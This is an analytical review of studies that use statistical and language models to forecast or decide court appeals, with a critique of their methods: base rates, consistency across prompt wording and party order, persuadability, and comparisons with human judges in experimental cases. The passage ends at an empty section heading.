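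Even the extra few points may not all be due to the judge. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so a specialist could be learning the habits of a court or the circumstances of local families. The facts on the form also came from the judge's own written decision, so a specialist may just have learned how that judge describes a case. Siblings could be a more serious problem, because Zambrano counted rulings by child when setting aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing. If one child's ruling was in the training data and a brother's was in the test, the specialist had probably already been trained on the answer. The generalist lacked this advantage because it was trained on other judges' families.

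The random-forest results give another reason for doubt. The specialist model for a judge in Caen, whom Zambrano calls Dacrons, beat the generalist on the cases of eight of the other 12 judges. That advantage can't have come from learning those judges' habits. The two models were practically tied on the generalist's own test cases, although the specialist was trained on only about 500 rulings.

On the other hand, the models trained on a single judge had only a few hundred rulings to learn from, and might have done better with more. Zambrano takes the results as support for legal realism. A more cautious reading is that which judge decides a case, or where, makes a modest difference in an area of law chosen because it gives judges so much discretion. Zambrano compared the models only with one another. It would help to know how they compare with a rule that always predicts the child will stay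 where the trial judge placed them, since Zambrano extracted that arrangement from the decisions.

### Chinese civil appeals

Chinese appeal courts can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence, so a forecaster has more to anticipate than in an American appeal. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) matched 10,000 civil appeal judgments with the first-instance judgments under appeal and tested 20 language models on five tasks, only the first of which comes close to forecasting.

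| Task | What the model receives | What kind of task it is |
|---|---|---|
| Predict reversal and the reason for it, in appeals without new information | The first judgment and the appellant's requests | Forecast |
| The same, in appeals with new information | The same, plus the appeal court's account of the facts | Worded as a forecast, but with text from the final judgment |
| Pick the relevant statutes from ten | The requests and the appeal court's account of the facts | Legal research |
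| Say whether each original claim should succeed | The facts from both judgments and the requests | Model decision, on facts the court wrote up |
| Write the appeal court's reasoning and ruling | The requests and the appeal court's account of the facts | Model decision, on facts the court wrote up |

Even in the first task, the appellant's requests come from the appeal judgment. They are usually a bare list, such as "revoke the judgment and dismiss the claims", so they probably reveal little about the outcome.

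The best general model on that task, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, had a macro F1 score of 45, and GPT-4.1 scored 33. Always answering "not reversed" would score about 22 if the court affirmed half of these appeals, as it did in the dataset as a whole. The scores understate how well the models predicted reversals, because a model lost credit if it correctly predicted a reversal but attributed it to a mistake of fact instead of a mistake of law. Later models may also do better. Still, Huang and colleagues got 56 from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen3 after training it on most of the dataset, so training on these courts' rulings seems to have helped more than general ability.

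All 20 models failed on the same 401 appeals, and the court had reversed in every one. Some of these appeals depended on details such as a legal limit on loan interest that changes with a published rate. The scoring partly explains the pattern, because models had to give the right reason for a reversal but not for an affirmance. The pattern also suggests that the models tended to accept a lower court's judgment if it read well.

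Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, asked the simpler question of whether the court would affirm or reverse. Chinese appeal courts reverse in about 10 or 11 percent of cases, but the test set had 500 affirmances and 500 reversals, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best system, which divided the work among four copies of a language model, scored 67 percent. If it were equally good at recognising both outcomes, only about one in five of its predicted reversals would be correct at the real reversal rate. The share may be lower still, because any new facts in the input came from the appeal judgment itself.

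Some recent work on appeals does outcome recovery rather than forecasting. *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, includes a prompt that tells the model to work out the ruling from the deciding court's final statements.

### Twenty-five arguments in California

A lawyer can now try forecasting without building a dataset. In the summer of 2025, the appellate specialist Kirk Jenkins gave ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 the transcripts of oral argument in the California Supreme Court's last 25 cases and asked them to predict the outcome and the vote in each. He wanted to know whether the justices come to argument with open minds or have already decided the case (Jenkins 2025, *Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?*).

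Twenty-five cases are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one. A forecaster who got 20 right would score 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 61 to 91 percent, so the true accuracy could be no better than a simple rule's. Even a perfect score wouldn't answer Jenkins's question, because, as with Stiglitz's model, a transcript can help a forecaster whether or not the argument changed anyone's mind.

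### What carries over to and from the Supreme Court

The federal courts of appeals decide far more cases than the US Supreme Court. The 12 regional courts decided 24,318 cases on the merits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), while the Supreme Court heard argument in 73 during its 2024 term. A researcher can therefore test a model on thousands of ordinary appeals from a single year, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for a lead of a few points, whereas Stiglitz had to judge his model's lead over "always reverse" on nine cases.

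Ordinary appeals are also more repetitive than Supreme Court cases. Thousands of Brazilian claimants dispute the same few benefits on similar facts, so a model can learn which kinds of ruling tend to be overturned. The model might also work on other benefit appeals in Brazil, as de Menezes-Neto and Clementino expect, although they tested it in only one region. It would be little use at the Supreme Court, which often takes a case because lower courts have disagreed about the law.

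The same nine justices hear nearly every Supreme Court case, so a forecaster can study each one's record, but a court of appeals with 12 judges can form 220 different panels of three. Until the court names the panel, a forecaster has to average over all of them, which makes methods based on the justices' voting patterns much less useful. The French results suggest that judge-specific models could recover some of this loss once the names are known, but the size of the gain in French custody cases is a poor guide to its size in, say, American contract appeals.

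Forecasters also work from different documents in different courts. Supreme Court forecasters can get the briefs and argument transcripts. The Brazilian and Chinese forecasts relied mainly on the lower court's judgment, and the French study used facts taken from the final decision. The whole advantage of Stiglitz's model in predicting case outcomes came from oral argument, which federal judges skip in more than 80 percent of appeals. His 82 percent figure therefore can't be applied to ordinary appeals, which also have a different reversal rate.

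The finding most likely to hold across courts is that a statistical model can beat experts who work alone from limited material. Models did so at the Supreme Court in 2002 and again in Brazilian benefit appeals, though the judges, cases and models were very different. Neither group of experts had both a full set of briefs and a chance to confer, as lawyers at a firm normally would when assessing an important appeal.

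## Asking a language model to decide real appeals from the briefs

A language model can also be used to decide how an appeal should come out, rather than to predict how the court will rule. When its answer differs from the court's, anyone judging which was right should first check whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

### Thirty-seven Supreme Court cases

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues appeals before the US Supreme Court, published two newsletter posts called "In AI We Trust" in June 2024. In the first, he compared asking a language model what a word ordinarily means to asking GPS for directions, and argued that a single AI would be more predictable than many separate judges. For the second, he gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, the briefs in every merits case the Court had decided so far that term and asked it to decide each case. *Generative Misinterpretation*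 (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), a law journal article critical of such experiments, quotes one of his prompts. In it, he told the model that it was a federal appellate judge and asked for a three-paragraph decision, with the last paragraph explaining who wins and why.

Claude reached the Court's result in 27 of the 37 cases, or 73 percent (Wilson interval 57 to 85 percent). Memorized rulings probably explain little of this, since Anthropic dates the model version February 29, 2024, before many of the rulings came out.

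How impressive 27 matches out of 37 is depends on how often the Court reversed. At its long-run reversal rate of 63 percent, guessing "reverse" every time would have matched about 23 results. At 73 percent, the rate in the following term, it would have matched 27, the same as Claude. The count alone therefore doesn't show that reading the briefs helped Claude. This matters less than it would for a forecaster, because Claude was answering a question about the law and had no reason to favor the more common outcome.

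In the ten cases where Claude disagreed with the Court, Unikowsky found its result "invariably reasonable", according to the extract in Marginal Revolution. His example was *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*, about immigrants whom judges had ordered deported in their absence. They wanted the orders cancelled because the government's first notice to them had left out the time of the hearing. The Court ruled for the government 5–4. Claude's result meets a fairly easy test of reasonableness, since four justices reached it too, but their votes don't show that the majority was wrong.

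In *DeVillier v. Texas*, a different kind of mismatch, the Court sent the case back without answering the question in the briefs. Landowners whose property had flooded asked whether they could sue a state directly under the Constitution for taking it, but Texas law already gave them a way to sue. Unikowsky put "a few" of the ten mismatches in this group. If that means three, removing them raises the score to 27 out of 34, or 79 percent. Removing them is sensible only if the same rule also removes any matches in which the Court avoided the question, because removing mismatches alone always raises the score.

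Unikowsky's later tests were mostly of writing and advocacy. After the Court decided *Smith v. Arizona*, on a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses, he had Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyse the problem and invent a better legal test than the Court's. Above the Law reported that Justice Kagan told a gathering of Ninth Circuit judges and lawyers that Claude had done "an exceptional job". In July 2025 he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, which he had argued himself, and put the justices' questions to it. He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, thought many of the answers plausible but noted that some missed the point of the question.

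Claude 3 Opus is nearly three years old and several generations behind, so its 73 percent is a poor guide to how often a current model would match the Court. The current rate could be higher or lower. If the justices don't always follow existing law, a better legal reasoner might match them less often.

### Do small changes flip the answer?

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that experiments like Unikowsky's have to close two gaps. Closing the reliability gap means showing that a method gives the same answer when someone repeats it with small, irrelevant changes. Closing the epistemic gap means showing that the answer measures what its users think it measures.

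To test reliability, Grimmelmann and colleagues reran published examples in which models had interpreted legal language. Several came from *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article on contracts by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. One concerned a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman found that an OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 95 percent to "second" as the next word in its answer and less than 1 percent to "first." OpenAI then withdrew that model. Grimmelmann and colleagues tested the replacement OpenAI recommended and found that "first" was more than twice as probable as "second."

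The models' answers also depended on how the question was posed. GPT-3.5 was twice as likely to choose "first" as "second" in a sentence beginning "The … filing", but five times as likely to choose "second" after "The date of the". In a multiple-choice version, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91 percent whichever filing was listed as A, and Claude 3 Sonnet did much the same. GPT-4 Turbo often gave no definite answer, but it chose the second filing 18 percent of the time when Jennie was divorcing Mark and 49 percent when Mark was divorcing Jennie.

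Another rerun used questions from a real insurance appeal, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and it had answered yes. The researchers asked a version of GPT-3.5 his questions 1,000 times. Twelve percent of the answers were yes, 8 percent were no, and the rest were noncommittal. When the researchers used more casual wording, starting with "whats landscaping mean?", yes answers fell to 7 percent and no answers rose to 42 percent.

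These results are a strong reason not to put a one-line question to an old chatbot and quote the reply in a judgment, but they are much weaker evidence against Unikowsky's exercise. The questions in the reruns were about what words mean, sometimes with a single word as the answer, and none of the reruns gave a model the briefs in an appeal. In the only rerun that used his model, Claude 3 Opus, the answer stayed the same when the options were swapped. The model gave the second filing in the prenuptial case a probability of at least 90 percent whether it was option A or option B. One question can't establish that the model was stable on 37 appeals, but the result does show that instability varied a good deal between models of the same period.

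Some of the best evidence of sensitivity to prompt wording in practice comes from Unikowsky, who proposed in October 2024 that AI should decide veterans' claims for benefits. If people feared that it would be too strict, he suggested, officials could track the share of veterans who succeeded and "tweak the prompts" until they were satisfied. This would work only if the wording of a prompt can change who gets benefits. Some changes would be proper instructions, such as who should get the benefit of the doubt. But an official who adjusts the wording until the share looks right won't know which changes produced it.

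Fixing one model and one prompt in advance would make the answers more repeatable, but as Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, it wouldn't explain why that model and prompt are the right ones. Unikowsky's argument about predictability has the same problem. A single AI judge could be more consistent than a bench of human judges, but someone would first have to choose it from many possible AI judges that decide some cases differently.

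### Does a persuasive opinion show a sound decision?

Unikowsky uses the Supreme Court's decisions as the standard of correctness when he says that Claude decided 27 cases correctly, but not when he prefers Claude's analysis in the other cases. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that this is inconsistent. Anyone who thinks Claude is better at judging than the Court has to say what good judging is and show that Claude does it, and counting agreements with the Court can't establish that.

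They are right that no results could have counted against Claude if every match is scored as its success and every mismatch as the Court's failure. But the Court's decisions, though imperfect, are still a useful standard for judging Claude's accuracy. If Claude had matched the justices in only five of the 37 cases, few lawyers would have concluded that the Court was wrong in the other 32.

Unikowsky's other evidence is that the model's opinions persuaded him. Grimmelmann and two colleagues respond by comparing opinions to exams. A good essay used to be evidence that a student understood the course, because hardly anyone could write one otherwise. Now that a chatbot can write one, at least two of the three have stopped giving take-home exams. They think that, for the same reason, a well-written judicial opinion has lost some of its value as evidence. They also imagine a judge who chooses the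 winner by watching which of two boxes her pet octopus eats from, then issues a respectable opinion that doesn't reveal how she decided.

Unikowsky's own tests support Grimmelmann and colleagues on this. He told Claude to write as a justice who believed that courts should stay out of racial gerrymandering disputes, and they report that he found the results of such exercises persuasive. So the model can write a good opinion for a result someone else has chosen. If a program tossed a coin to pick the winner in each of the 37 cases and had Claude write the opinions, most would seem reasonable, because most Supreme Court cases have respectable arguments on both sides.

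A coin toss would have matched the Court in about 18 or 19 of the 37 cases. Claude matched it in 27, so it wasn't guessing at random in all of them. It might still have been guessing almost at random in several of the ten mismatches, and a lawyer couldn't tell from reading those ten opinions.

A defender of Claude could reply that human judges' reasoning is hidden too. Some judges may decide by instinct and leave a clerk to find the reasons. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that adjudication is a social practice with rules about process, so a judge's conflict of interest taints a decision even if the opinion is flawless. This is a good argument about who should have the power to decide cases, but it has less force for someone who only wants to know whether the model found something the court missed, because the soundness of a legal argument doesn't depend on who made it. That person only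 needs to know whether the model's result depends on the reasons it gives. If it does, removing a decisive fact should change the result, and swapping the parties' names shouldn't.

The GPS comparison has a similar weakness. Unikowsky reasons that a model which has read nearly the whole internet must know how people use words. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that exposure to text doesn't guarantee learning from it, since someone could read the same text aloud to a tortoise. The reason to consult a language model is its performance on tests, and a test needs a standard that doesn't come from the model. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams that used a survey of 2,800 English speakers as its standard. Three of the four ways of questioning ChatGPT gave results that differed significantly from the survey.

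Some legal tasks have answers that can be checked. In the experiments reported in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid parts of contracts, and AI agents worked out what was missing better than people did, including lawyers. The researchers still thought courts should treat such output as evidence for the parties to contest. In an appeal like *Campos-Chaves*, no hidden text establishes who should have won. Constitutional cases are even less like the contract task. After asking ChatGPT and Claude to decide the Supreme Court's abortion and college admissions cases, the researchers writing in Lawfare argued that AI can't remove the need for moral and political judgment.

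### How far advocates sway a model judge

A model that works only from briefs might side with the better brief, even if the other party has the better case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 real appeals, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They chose appeals in which the judges had disagreed, because a dissent suggests that competent lawyers could decide the case either way.

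An OpenAI model, o1, first summarised each case from the published opinions. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and said who should win. The prompt asked how a court in the relevant country "should decide", so the roughly 24,000 answers were the models' own decisions.

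Each advocate was equally likely to get either side of a case. If the writing made no difference, any advocate should therefore beat any other about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that as

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials).

A score of 0 means the two advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to more than 90 percent of the time. The strongest was usually GPT-5.1 and the weakest GPT-4o.

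They then reran the trials between those two advocates with the parties in the opposite order. The table gives results for six of the 20 judges. The last column gives an estimated range for how often two runs of an identical prompt would disagree. The estimate comes from a separate test in which the judges saw no arguments, and it is a range because the study reports only how often each judge gave its usual answer.

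| Model judge | Wins for the stronger advocate in the most lopsided pairing | Results that changed with party order | Expected disagreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 8–15% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 12–21% |
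| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 28–40% |

GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability score in the first column, but reversing the order of the parties changed its answer more than half the time. An advocate can't persuade a judge that picks almost at random, so a low score is evidence of independence only if the judge also gives consistent answers.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that party order has a substantial effect beyond the ordinary variation between runs. This is clearly true for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 18 percent disagreement is at least three times what we'd expect from repetition. Gemini's 11 percent is within the range that repetition alone could produce. Rerunning the same arguments in the same order and using that as the comparison would settle the question, since a model may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to read.

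If GPT-5.1 found a good point that GPT-4o had missed, a judge should rule for it more often. To test whether content mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against themselves, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32, though only the largest was statistically significant on its own. Legal content therefore seems to have some influence. It is harder to defend Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to favour whichever side made fewer separate arguments, or the opposite preference in all four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

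A 300-word argument is also very different from a Supreme Court brief. The facts came from a summary of the judges' opinions. No human judges took part, so the study can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. Both sides in a Supreme Court case often have specialist lawyers, who may differ less in quality than GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o do. In an ordinary appeal, the gap could be much larger, since a prisoner without a lawyer may face an experienced government attorney.

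This sensitivity can distort Claude's matches with a court as well as its mismatches. If one side's brief was much better, it may have persuaded both the justices and Claude, so their agreement would partly reflect good advocacy.

### Checks to make before counting a mismatch

Suttle and Lillis also looked for a consistent preference in each case, across all the arguments a judge had read. The six strongest closed set-ups, two each of Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and GPT-5.1, had a statistically significant preference for one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases and no detectable preference in the other two to four. At the same rate, a model would have no detectable preference in five to ten of 37 appeals. If it chose almost at random in those appeals, about half of them, or two to five, would be mismatches. A quarter to a half of ten mismatches could therefore be noise. This is only an illustration,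 since Unikowsky used an older model, full briefs and different cases, but it is reason enough not to base a theory on a mismatch from a single run.

Repeating the run is the easiest check. Four identical answers are weak evidence, because a coin would land the same way four times in a row one time in eight. Nine or more out of ten for the same side is better evidence, since a coin would do that only about one time in fifty. Each run should start in a new session. In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave each AI judge an argument for the side it had originally rejected. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer reasoning changed its answer 11 percent of the time when it was given the argument afresh, but 55 percent of the time when the argument was presented as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Asking "are you sure?" in the same chat may therefore mostly measure how readily the model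 defers to its user.

Repeating the same prompt can't reveal whether a model always reacts to the same irrelevant detail. To test for that, the researcher needs several wordings of the request, all written before seeing any results. They should differ in tone, sentence structure and the parties' names, but not in the legal task. "You are a federal appellate judge" is risky in a Supreme Court case because most federal appellate judges have no power to overrule the Supreme Court's precedents. Changing the role to "Supreme Court justice" could therefore change the answer for a valid legal reason.

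The researcher should also reverse the order of the briefs, along with the order in which the final question names the parties, and compare the number of results that change with the number that change between identical runs. Five wordings in two orders, with four runs of each combination, come to 40 runs per appeal, or 1,480 for Unikowsky's 37 cases. A reasonable rule might be to count a mismatch as the model's view only if at least 36 of the 40 runs agree and no wording or order produces a majority for the other side. Choosing the threshold in advance matters more than its exact value.

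Differences in the quality of the briefs are harder to remove. A single strong model can rewrite both sides' arguments at equal length, using only the authorities and facts in the originals, and a lawyer can check that nothing important is missing. A more thorough method, based on the design of the persuadability study, has a strong writer and a weak writer each prepare briefs for both sides, and the model decides the case with every combination. If the side with the strong writer wins either way, the quality of the briefs is determining the model's decision.

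The original briefs should stay in the test, since the court read them. If the model disagrees with the court on the original briefs but agrees with it on versions rewritten to equalise the advocacy, the difference in advocacy probably explains the mismatch. If it disagrees on both, that explanation is much less likely. If it disagrees only on the rewritten briefs, the rewriting may have changed the case.

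This leaves some appeals in which the model has no stable answer. The researcher should report them separately, because counting them as matches or mismatches reintroduces the noise. The researcher should also apply the same checks to the matches, or the final disagreement rate will be too low.

A model could pass all of these checks and still decide cases badly. A model that always reverses would give the same answer on every run, in every wording and in either order, however good the briefs are. The last check is therefore to make a change that should affect the decision. In *Campos-Chaves*, the researcher could rewrite the facts so that the government never sent any notice of the hearing, and see whether a model that had sided with the government changes its decision.

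## Experiments in which judges and models decide the same appeal

Researchers can test human judges, as well as models, by changing one fact in an appeal and seeing whether the decision changes. They write the case themselves and give different versions to different judges at random, so any difference in the decisions too large for chance must come from the changed fact. Published rulings can't provide this test, because an old appeal can't be sent back to the same judges with one fact altered. If likeable defendants won more real appeals than unpleasant ones, sympathy might be the reason, but they might also have had better lawyers or weaker evidence against them. Researchers can also give a model the same papers the judges read, and the model can't have memorised a ruling on the altered case because none exists.

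### Thirty-one judges and a war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had been the Yugoslav army's highest-ranking officer. He supported a Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians, and in 2011 the trial judges convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. Spamann and Klöhn kept one legal question from his appeal, whether the prosecution must prove that a defendant "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes or only that he knew about them and gave substantial help.

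The tribunal's own appeals chamber overturned Perišić's conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, but in 2014 it held in *Šainović* that no such proof was necessary.

Spamann and Klöhn replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and helped run a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. They also varied the precedent, giving some judges *Šainović*, which supported affirming the conviction, and others *Vasiljević*, a 2004 decision that supported reversing it. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions of the appeal.

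*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared how 31 judges and 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same appeal. Posner and Saran then ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version of the appeal. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report, and the head counts are inferred from the judges' percentages.

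| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for affirming | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for affirming | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% |

In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. They were wrong about the judges. Fourteen of the 15 judges who had the unsympathetic defendant affirmed, compared with nine of the 16 who had the sympathetic one. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the raw numbers even run the wrong way: 11 of 17 judges affirmed when the precedent supported affirming, and 12 of 14 when it supported reversing. (Spamann and Klöhn first reported a gap of 45 points between the two defendants. It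 is 37 points in the data used here, which correct the votes of three judges who chose "reverse" but wrote reasons for affirming.)

The students did the opposite, affirming about 92 percent of the time with one precedent and 60 percent with the other, but about 77 percent of the time with either defendant. GPT-4o affirmed in 98 percent of runs with one precedent and 76 percent with the other. Changing the defendant's character shifted its affirmance rate by only 6 points, which could easily be chance.

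The result for the judges depends on very few people. Only eight of the 31 reversed, and six of those eight were among the ten who had the sympathetic defendant and the precedent against him. When the precedent favoured the defence, one judge reversed for the sympathetic defendant and one for the unsympathetic defendant. Chance would produce a sympathy effect this strong only about one time in 40, so the effect is probably real. But there is no obvious reason why a helpful precedent should hurt a sympathetic defendant, and Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample produced this pattern.

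*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reported a later experiment that also found no precedent effects. In it, 299 judges from seven countries, including France, China and India, decided an international criminal appeal.

Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as a formalist, a judge who follows legal rules and precedent, and the human judges as realists, who also respond to other considerations. These labels fairly describe what changed each group's answers. But when precedent called for reversal, GPT-4o followed it in only 12 of 50 runs, and precedent affected the students' decisions more than GPT-4o's. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may lean towards affirming because most real appeals fail and its training text reflects that.

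GPT-4o's decisions also varied somewhat. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 produced the opposite decision, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

The judges' explanations discuss the precedent, the statute and occasionally policy, but never the defendant's character, so nobody could have discovered the sympathy effect by reading them. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations and the judges in 61 percent, although the judges also wrote less. GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students', but its reasons did not. The students brought up policy in 63 percent of their explanations, the judges in 16 percent and GPT-4o in none.

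### Other models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times, changing GPT-4o's settings or using one of six other models. In 12 of these runs, the model's affirmance rates were closer on average to the students' than to the judges'.

GPT-4o's and Gemini 3 Pro's rates were both closer to the students' than to the judges', but the two models behaved very differently. GPT-4o's rates differed from the students' by 11 points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 33. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from the students by about 34 points and from the judges by about 58. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by 58 to 60 points, so it almost certainly followed the precedent nearly every time. It was therefore unlike the students as well as the judges, since three in five students affirmed when the precedent supported reversing.

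The exception was GPT-4.1, which came within 7 points of the judges on average at one temperature setting (temperature controls how random a model's output is). At a slightly lower setting, it affirmed more often when the precedent supported reversing than when it supported affirming. It seems unlikely that GPT-4.1 decides like an experienced judge at one setting but not at the other.

Some of the newer models did react to the defendant's character. The defendant made a difference in four of the eight runs in which a model could take in the full documents, once in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had missed these cues because it worked partly from summaries. But the details about the defendant were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Only the trial judgment and the precedent were summarized. A difference between the models themselves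 is at least as likely an explanation.

### Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. First they asked it to forecast how many of 25 judges would affirm, instead of asking it to decide the appeal. It answered 18 for three versions of the appeal and 17 for the fourth. The average, 71 percent, is close to the 74 percent of real judges who affirmed. But the judges' rate ranged from 40 to 100 percent across the four versions, while the forecasts barely varied.

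Next they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. In one explanation it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but wrote that this did "not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". The prompt did eliminate the effect of precedent, and the average gap between GPT-4o and the judges shrank from 21 to 18 points, the smallest gap under any of the prompts. The model's results thus moved closer to the judges' without becoming sensitive to sympathy, which had apparently influenced the judges. A falling disagreement rate can therefore mislead a researcher who looks only at outcomes.

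Another attempt used Lon Fuller's 1949 article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o read the article and predicted how the five would rule on Horvat's conviction when the precedent was against him. It predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the appeal itself, it affirmed every time. As a "realist", it used moral and policy arguments to defend the precedent.

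Asking the model to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment made no important difference. But when asked to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been correct, it disagreed with the trial court far more often when the precedent supported reversal. This suggests that some of its reluctance to reverse came from the role of appeal judge.

The scholar prompt was also the only one under which the defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions. Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did. They nevertheless present this as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges, and the abstract of an earlier draft had reported "no success" with prompting. Either their description swaps the two defendants by mistake, or GPT-4o reacted to an irrelevant detail differently from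 the judges.

### A car accident and two states' laws

Some critics of the first experiment pointed out that a war-crimes appeal is an unusual case for an American judge. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, used an ordinary case. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a question in a lawsuit over a car accident. The question was one for a trial court, not an appeal.

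Beatrice Parker was badly hurt in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. The court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- The lawsuit was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule: apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard: apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.
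- Either the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic of the two. One might be a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer.

The researchers fixed the correct answer for each version in advance. In the Wyoming version, it was the law of the state where the accident happened. In the South Dakota version, it was the law of the state where both friends had been living, because South Dakota's precedents favored that choice.

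In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same documents and ran it 25 times on each of the eight versions. It chose the correct law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 decisions, or 52 percent. If the judges had refused to apply the cap in every version, they would have been correct 33 times.

| State and what its law required | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
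|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule), no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule), cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard), no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard), cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges were correct 77 percent of the time under the rule and 46 percent under the standard. Nearly four in five judges decided under the standard, which lowers their overall score. If all eight versions counted equally, as they did for GPT-5, the judges' score would be 61 percent.

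Thirteen judges are too few to establish that rules hold judges to the law better than standards do. Klerman and Spamann (2021) wrote in their working paper of "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more, but changed this to "at best weak evidence" in the published version. They acknowledge a further problem with the design, which is that the two states' laws differ in what they favour as well as in how loosely they are worded. A judge who felt that the law of the accident state ought to govern accidents would score 100 percent in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, even if the difference between rules and standards had no effect.

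Sympathy for one party or the other had no detectable effect on these judges, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the war-crimes appeal, where such an effect was the main finding. The judges may instead have disliked the cap. They chose Nebraska law 69 percent of the time, though it was correct in only 54 percent of their cases, and they were least accurate where South Dakota's standard required the cap. Posner and Saran note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's own court did so in 2019, after the experiment. The sample is too small to prove that the judges were avoiding the cap, but that explanation is more plausible than a preference for Nebraska law itself.

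Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92 percent, GPT-4o at 90, o4-mini at 79 and Llama 4 Maverick at 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50, close to the judges' 52, but GPT-4.1 did so by applying the law of the friends' home state every time, which is always correct in South Dakota and never in Wyoming. Posner and Saran see a clear trend in which the most advanced models follow the law most faithfully. The top two models support this, but GPT-4o, the oldest of the group, beat four later models.

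### How wrong were the judges?

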